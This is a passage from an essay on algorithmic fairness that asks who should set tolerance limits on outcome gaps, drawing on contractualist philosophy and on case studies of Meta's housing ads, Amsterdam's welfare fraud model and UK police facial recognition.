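| The largest single complaint, once the results are known | 11 | 5 | Lower |
| All complaints added up | 220 | 300 | Present |
| One applicant's prospects before the decision | 2.75 | 3.75 | Present |

Scanlon does not allow many small complaints to outweigh one person's larger complaint. This protects small groups from having their losses outweighed by a large majority's minor gains. But in the first row, it means the lender should lower the cut-off as long as one more person would repay, no matter how many others would default.

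The third row avoids this without adding up different people's complaints. Before the decision, each of the 80 has a 25% chance of repaying and is better off without the loan, so none has a reason to object to the present cut-off. This seems the natural comparison for a lender, which has to decide before it knows the results. It is less satisfying for bail, because a wrongly jailed defendant may not be consoled by the fact that the policy improved everyone's prospects.

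Refusing to count people causes problems in other cases. In an example from John Taurek, a lifeguard can save either five swimmers on one rock or one on another. Each of the six has the same complaint about drowning, so it seems that numbers are irrelevant and the lifeguard should toss a coin. Some contractualists reply that one of the five could object that the lifeguard would toss a coin even if she weren't there, so her life makes no difference to the decision. On this view, numbers can break a tie between equal complaints.

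A tie-break doesn't help when complaints are nearly equal. Parfit's discussion suggests a case in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for one day less. Comparing complaints one at a time favours sparing the one person, which is very hard to accept. Parfit proposed letting people combine their complaints, while giving stronger claims to those who are worse off.

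A compromise called the Relevance View counts smaller complaints only if they are close enough in strength to the largest one. Van Gils (2019) argues that the view works only when there are two groups with competing claims. A change in a lender's cut-off can affect more than two groups, such as reliable applicants, likely defaulters and existing customers whose interest rates might rise. Some adding up of complaints seems unavoidable for a policy that affects thousands of people.

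Under Scanlon's test, whoever sets a policy must be able to justify it to each person it affects, including the worst affected. This keeps the most attractive part of the appeal to acceptance, but the people affected no longer have the authority to decide whether the policy is fair. Someone has to judge which objections are reasonable, and may make mistakes that the affected people's own knowledge could help prevent. Actual acceptance and complaints are therefore still useful as evidence of burdens that the judge might have missed. The test also cannot replace agreed principles, since people who disagree about justice will often disagree about what is reasonable.

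### Whether the gap is the right thing to ask about

Narayanan thinks that debates about fair algorithms often start from the wrong question, because we can learn little from an algorithm's statistical properties about whether the system around it treats people justly. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not committed and might never commit, which many legal scholars consider unjust to any defendant.

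Hiring tools are another of his examples. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether its tool predicts job performance. A tool that scored people at random could show no disparity and still demean applicants by making them perform for a machine. Employers mostly use such tools to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and seldom to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them, a difference that an audit of a single tool would not detect.

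In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) objects to judging decisions one at a time. A perfectly accurate risk tool would satisfy both sides in the COMPAS dispute, but by Chouldechova's figures it would still flag the 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants who reoffended. Green attributes that difference in reoffending to past and present discrimination, so jailing people based on even perfect predictions would add to the injustice.

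Green would act before and after the decision instead. Better access to education, welfare and housing can reduce crime and so narrow the difference in risk. Courts can also make a high score less harmful, such as by offering support or detaining fewer people. Several US jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. For lending, the equivalents would be to narrow the difference in savings and make a refusal less damaging.

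If Narayanan and Green are right, survey respondents can give sincere, informed answers about whether a gap of 5 or 10 points is acceptable, and the survey can still miss the main injustice. For example, respondents may accept a gap in detention rates without anyone asking them whether courts should detain people based on a prediction at all.

Limits are still needed while courts, employers and lenders go on using the systems. Reform of bail or schooling takes years, and an institution that sets no limit in the meantime in effect tolerates any gap. Narayanan himself treats fairness measures as useful diagnostics and lists cases where public scrutiny of a disparity led to changes. Facebook altered how it delivers advertisements, Amazon scrapped its recruitment tool, and a British police force changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer areas. Green also keeps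 the usual statistical tests for decisions that neither reflect nor worsen social hierarchies.

A greater worry is that meeting a limit on unequal outcomes could give a bad system a good reputation, as bias audits may have done for hiring tools. Narayanan concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms. Without that evidence, it is better to restrict what a passing result can justify than to stop measuring. A court could hold its risk tool to a limit while it reconsiders detention, as long as it doesn't cite the result as a reason to keep detaining people.

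## Who should set the limit?

The tolerance limit a court sets for its risk tool may depend on whom it asks. *Value Cards* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a computer science class in which students chose among eight models trained on ProPublica's COMPAS data. The models' false positive rates ranged from 1% to 87% and their miss rates from 3.4% to 94%. Some students received cards describing the people involved, with judges caring most about accuracy and defendants about false positives. One of the more accurate models was right 70.4% of the time, but wrongly flagged 15.1% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 5.7% of the white ones. A judge could accept that model while a Black defendant objected to it, as in the original COMPAS dispute.

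### Developers

In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) imagine a court choosing among three risk tools. The first predicts well overall but overstates the risk more often for Black and male defendants. The second errs equally often in every group, but slightly more often overall. The third matches the first's accuracy and the second's equal error rates, but needs more sensitive personal data. They argue that if no statute, regulation or precedent ranks accuracy, equality and privacy, "almost any conscientious and well-considered decision" about priorities should count as fair enough.

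They add the condition that the system must not be needlessly bad in any respect. A developer who could shrink a gap without making anything else worse has to do so. They also want developers to ask first whether to sort people at all, since a lottery or a queue may be better when applicants barely differ or the available measures are poor.

Developers know which trade-offs are possible and can change a model quickly. Bambauer and Zarsky are also right that developers need to know the priorities in advance. Otherwise, a critic can always find some measure on which the system fails.

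One objection to letting developers set the limit is that they have a conflict of interest. A lender that chooses a limit of 10 points instead of 5 may keep more profit, while the refused applicants bear the loss. Careful thought doesn't remove this conflict, and a lender could write an equally thorough memo in favour of 5 points or 20. Bambauer and Zarsky want developers to document and justify such decisions, which helps outsiders spot carelessness but not a well-argued preference for profit. They offer their standard as guidance while the law is unsettled, and it is more convincing as a stopgap than as a permanent arrangement.

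### Legislators, regulators and courts

A legislature has an authority that a lender lacks, because voters can remove a legislature that sets a bad limit. It can also bind every lender at once, so that a lender with a strict limit doesn't lose business to one with a lax limit.

Legislators seldom set a numerical limit on unequal outcomes, which Bambauer and Zarsky call "abdication". The EU's AI Act requires accuracy, privacy and protection against bias, but it doesn't set minimum levels for these aims or rank them. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Trump administration later rescinded, warned developers about disparities but didn't specify which ones were tolerable. Its first example of discrimination was a lender that charged more to refinance the student loans of people who had attended a historically Black university. The study behind the example compared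 only three invented applicants, from Howard University, New Mexico State University and New York University. Graduates of Howard and New York University differ in employment and income, so a lender could not tell from the example how much of the price gap was unfair, or how much accuracy to give up to reduce it.

Bambauer and Zarsky attribute the vagueness to what the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls "taboo trade-offs". A politician who announced how many extra false alarms Black defendants should tolerate would anger people whatever the number, but hardly anyone objects to a law against bias.

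Regulators can be more specific than legislatures and can revise a number without new legislation, but they are easier to deter or redirect. Colorado's insurance regulator had still not adopted its 5-point test two years after drafting it, and US federal agencies have dropped decades-old disparate-impact standards. Courts hear both sides and examine an actual gap, but usually after the harm has occurred, and the dispute over one ratio in *Seymour-Smith* took nine years.

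### Experts

A legislature that demanded a gap of at most 2 points on every measure might unknowingly require a nearly useless algorithm. Statisticians could warn it of this and tell it how many applicants an auditor would need to enforce the limit. Their expertise is a reason to let them choose the limit too, but not necessarily a sufficient one.

Philosophers of science have long argued that even technical conclusions involve value judgements. Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough. He noted that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Scientists should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

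The audit of 1,000 applicants per group could not show that the lender had breached a 5-point limit. But if the auditor starts with no view about the size of the gap, there is about a 92% chance that the true gap exceeds 5 points. An auditor who thinks a false accusation is 19 times as bad as a missed breach needs to be 95% sure, and so should not report a breach. One who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad needs to be only 50% sure, and so should report it. They disagree only about how bad each mistake is, and statistical expertise doesn't settle which of them is right.

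Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists could report the probability and let others decide what to do. An auditor could likewise report only the 92%. But Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that value judgements enter much earlier. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to classify ambiguous slides of liver tissue, and they counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides. Counting the doubtful cases as tumours raises the risk of a false alarm but lowers the risk of missing a danger, and that choice shapes the data used to calculate the probability.

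*Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) criticises a similar division of labour in AI, in which engineers calculate how much accuracy would be lost at each level of fairness and other people choose among the options. The engineers' figures describe a model, not what happens when people use it. For instance, the health care algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs used past medical costs as a stand-in for illness. A change that made it worse at predicting costs could have made it better at finding sick patients, so the apparent loss of accuracy might not have been a real one. Experts are needed to show what a limit would do, but whoever chooses the limit should also ask how they measured its effects.

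### The people affected

According to the all-affected principle in political theory, people significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong applies this principle to the choice of fairness measures. Each measure serves some people's interests better than others', so Wong regards the choice as political. Researchers who treat it as technical are choosing for the public without consulting them.

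Wong doesn't propose a referendum. The proposal adapts a framework called accountability for reasonableness, which Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for health services that cannot pay for every treatment. People disagree about which patients should come first, and no detailed principle settles the matter, so Daniels and Sabin looked for a process that even the patients who lose would have reason to accept. For algorithms, it has four conditions:

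1. The decision-maker publishes its choice and the reasons for it. Wong adds that it must explain in plain language who would gain and who would lose.
2. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, which a broad range of affected people can help to test.
3. People can challenge the decision, and the decision-maker revises it in light of new evidence or arguments.
4. Public regulation ensures that the first three conditions are met, including by private companies.

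Critics object that nobody has defined "fair-minded". Wong therefore considers a stricter second condition, from Gabriele Badano, which favours the choice whose strongest opponents object to it least. The median rule can let a majority impose a large loss on each member of a minority to avoid a small loss of its own. In such a case, Badano's condition would favour the stricter limit.

Even so, two lenders could follow all four conditions and arrive at limits of 3 and 12 points. The limit also depends on who counts as affected. A lender that invites only refused applicants will probably hear demands for a stricter limit than one that also invites borrowers who fear higher interest rates. Wong also assumes that using an algorithm is permissible, which the people affected may dispute.

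In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that the demand for participation rests on weak grounds, duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that create new injustices, can be morally short-sighted and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted it. Himmelreich would instead make the public bodies that already govern AI more democratic. Lending illustrates the point about resources. If every lender held meetings about every model, the people with the least spare time would find it hardest to attend.

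In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply that eight common arguments against democratising AI are misconceptions. Himmelreich's alternative also depends on existing institutions doing their job. If legislators leave the priorities undecided, as Bambauer and Zarsky say they do, excluding the public leaves the decision to developers.

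### Meta and the Justice Department

Three decisions show how these arrangements work in practice. In June 2022 the US Justice Department settled a housing discrimination case against Meta, Facebook's owner. The government had alleged that Meta's algorithms used traits such as race and sex to predict who would find a housing advertisement relevant. Under the settlement, Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see an advertisement with everyone eligible to see it and adjusts delivery to make the two audiences more alike.

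Audacy's *Meta changes ad algorithm system as part of DOJ settlement* reports that Meta had to meet its targets in stages. By the end of 2023, the variance had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements when measured by sex and 81% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. Such precise figures suggest that the negotiators started from what the system could achieve rather than from a view about how much inequality is fair.

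The variance is roughly the share of views that would have to go to other groups for the actual audience to match the eligible one. If half the eligible people are women but women get 60% of the views, the variance is 10%. That meets the target, although a man's chance of seeing the advertisement is only two-thirds of a woman's. An advertisement could also meet the target without reaching anyone in a minority that makes up 8% of the eligible audience, since only 8% of the views would have to move.

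Government lawyers and Meta chose these numbers, and a court oversaw the agreement. People looking for homes were represented only through the government. In 2025 Imana, Korolova and colleagues published tests of the system with real advertisements. It reduced the variance but raised the price of reaching each person, so advertisers reached fewer people with the same budget. The researchers add that the settlement allowed levelling down, because Meta could reduce the variance by giving people less access to housing advertisements overall.

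The limit was also temporary, as court oversight was due to last until June 2026, according to Next TV's *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight*. When a negotiated limit expires, someone has to negotiate or sue again to replace it, and the federal government has meanwhile given cases about unequal effects low priority.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model that would select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, so a wrongful flag is a real burden. The city's staff had to decide how to measure that burden. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

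| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the others. The city chose to equalise the third, so that the same share of each group would be wrongly investigated. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones needed investigating. So even if the city had lowered the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly investigated to 13.7%, matching the Dutch share, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for Dutch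 ones.

The city consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Staff removed variables that the council considered discriminatory, such as age. But in March 2022 the council called on the city to end the experiment. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the council considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

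The city carried on. In May it found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Staff then reweighted past cases in the training data, which almost closed the gap. The council had sent its letter before this correction, but it objected to using such a model at all, so equalising the errors did not address that objection.

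Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to the corrected version, warning that it could still discriminate against groups such as women with a migration background. Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened both the gap between parents and other applicants and the gap in the share of flags that were wrong.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model seemed to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. But Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly any better at finding faulty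 applications.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the project that November. The elected city council, which hadn't heard about the pilot until the month it was due to launch, agreed the following April. Civil servants chose the fairness measure, and a politician decided when the remaining bias was too much. Benefit recipients influenced which variables the model used, but not whether the city built it.

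Stopping the pilot also had drawbacks. The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte, and applications went back to caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. The model's manager said the city could not "definitely" show that the model didn't discriminate. In effect, the city set a limit near zero for the model and required proof that it was met, but set no limit for the caseworkers. A higher standard for a new system can be reasonable, since stopping a pilot is easier than replacing an established service. But the caseworkers' bias was also a reason to act, and Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told reporters that the council had always considered the old process discriminatory.

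The city government has since abolished the Participation Council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) allows a newer advisory council up to twelve seats and reserves at least six for clients or representatives of their organisations, but the council still only advises.

### The British police database

Smart Check at least had a stated fairness measure. British police apparently set no tolerance limit when they tried to reduce a disparity in their facial recognition searches. Officers can compare a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs, and a cut-off determines how confident the software must be before it suggests a match. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that wrong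 matches were more common for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher cut-off, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, police forces complained, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

The police therefore kept three-quarters of their leads, but this meant more wrong matches for some groups than for others. Judging whether that was worthwhile would require knowing how many of the extra leads pointed to the right person. A fall from 56% to 14% would be a serious loss if most of them did, and hardly any loss if most were mistakes.

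In later tests, the software's false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people, according to Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. A limit of 5 percentage points would rule out the gap between Black and white people but allow the gap between Asian and white people, even though the rate for Asian people is 100 times the rate for white people. For errors this rare, a limit on the ratio would make more sense.

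The police chiefs made the choice after hearing from the forces that wanted more leads. There is no sign that they consulted anyone at risk of a wrong match. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the data protection regulator's deputy commissioner said that the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, described "a concerning in-built bias" once the test results were public.

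This case is awkward for Bambauer and Zarsky because the chiefs knew about the bias, weighed it against "operational effectiveness" and recorded their reasoning, so their decision might well count as considered. The law did not clearly settle the priorities. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not checking whether its live facial recognition software was biased, but that duty does not set a maximum disparity. An organisation that benefits from the answer can too easily meet the "well-considered" test unless the test requires it to hear from the people who could be harmed.

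### What happens when people take part

The group behind the Glasgow credit study has since let people create their own fairness tests. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people without AI training a credit-rating model and helped them turn their ideas about fairness into 47 criteria a computer could check. Most of their tolerance limits were between 0% and 20%, similar to the limits other lay people had chosen, but two participants rejected a single fixed limit and set different ones for different situations.

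Eighteen of the 47 criteria were rules about what information the model could use, rather than about gaps in outcomes. Ten of these banned features such as gender or a registered telephone. A regulator can't state such a rule as a tolerance limit on a disparity, so asking the public only for a number would miss much of what these participants cared about.

Some of their rules also conflict. One participant wanted credit history to count for more than any other feature, while another wanted it to count for less than savings, and no model can do both. Many participants seemed to expect compromise, since several required only some of their own criteria to pass, but someone would still have to choose between one person's criteria and another's.

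Luo and colleagues recruited participants through a university's notices and social media. None of them was waiting for this model to decide on a loan, so they were "affected" only in the sense that most people apply for credit at some point. Each of the 18 participants spent about 95 minutes with a researcher. The sessions took nearly 30 hours in total, which gives some support to Himmelreich's worry about resources.

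Cho and Wu (2026), in *AGORA*, used language models to simulate residents at public meetings and studied whether it matters who attends. In each meeting, eight simulated residents discussed a plan for bus routes. A planning program made a proposal, the residents criticised it and voted, and the program revised it, for up to eight rounds. The researchers filled some meetings mainly with wealthy older car owners and others mainly with people who depended on buses.

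In half of the runs with discussion, a plan also had to pass three "gates". It needed an average vote of at least 0.55 out of 1, and it could leave at most 20% of travel demand unserved. The third gate set tolerance limits on how much worse or better than average any group could fare. For example, each group's unserved share had to be within 25 percentage points of the overall share.

On a network with 15 stops, it made little difference who attended, and the gates reduced the difference further. The typical passenger cost, a measure that includes travel time, ranged from 17.05 to 17.90 across the eight kinds of meeting without gates and from 16.71 to 17.20 with them. On a network with 30 stops, however, only 20% to 50% of runs produced a plan that passed the same gates, mainly because too many trips went unserved. Cho and Wu conclude that the thresholds must be adjusted to each network.

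Discussion did not clearly improve the plans. On the smaller network, a plan the program picked from a published list without discussion had a passenger cost of 15.09 and let 99% of passengers travel without changing buses. After discussion with gates, the passenger cost was about 17 and only 79% could travel without changing, although the operator's costs fell by more than half. Cho and Wu don't claim that their characters behave like real residents, so the simulation is better evidence about how gates work than about what people would decide. It also doesn't show who should set the gates, since the researchers chose them before the meetings began.

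### Dividing the decision

An arrangement like the one in the simulation could work for real algorithms. A legislature would set a ceiling on disparity, each institution would choose its own limit below that ceiling together with the people it affects, and anyone harmed could contest the result.

An elected body should set the ceiling because the ceiling is mainly meant to protect people whom a local majority might outvote. That body would have to specify the measure and whether the limit applies to a difference or a ratio, or the ceiling would miss gaps like the one between Asian and white people in the police tests. The ceiling should probably be fairly loose, because the same limit requires much larger sacrifices from some institutions than from others. Experts could estimate those sacrifices for each kind of decision before legislators vote.

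A loose ceiling leaves much to local choice. Under a ceiling of 10 points, one lender might reach 3 points with almost no loss, while another could not get below 8 without refusing many good borrowers. The first lender shouldn't be free to stay at 10. A rule could require each lender to publish its limit, the alternatives it rejected and who would have gained from them. This would combine Bambauer and Zarsky's demand for considered choices with Wong's demand for public reasons. The lender would still propose its own limit, but others would also judge it.

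A few complaints from people who find a safeguard inconvenient should also not be enough to loosen it. According to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, South Wales Police publishes its cut-off for live facial recognition, 0.64, and allows a lower one only with a full written rationale. Police can still lower such cut-offs without a judge's approval. If the police chiefs had needed to send the data protection regulator their reasons for lowering the database cut-off, the regulator would have known about the bias a year earlier.

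The right to contest has to cover more than individual mistakes. A refused applicant can show that she would have repaid, but she cannot tell from her own case whether outcomes differ between groups. Regulators and organisations that represent applicants would need the figures for each group and the power to bring a complaint. In Amsterdam, journalists could examine the model only because the city answered a request for public records. People should also be able to contest the decision to use an algorithm at all, which was the Participation Council's main objection.

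A right of appeal is unlikely to make people content with the system. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in welfare AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition to it. Appeals are still worth having because they can correct wrong decisions and provide evidence that a limit is too loose.

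The main danger of dividing the decision is that each party can blame another. Legislators could set a ceiling too high to matter and praise local choice, while companies treat the ceiling as a target and cite it as proof of fairness. A strict default would make this harder. For example, a lender might be held to a limit of 2 points unless it had published and defended its own, which would give it a good reason to start discussing what the limit should be.
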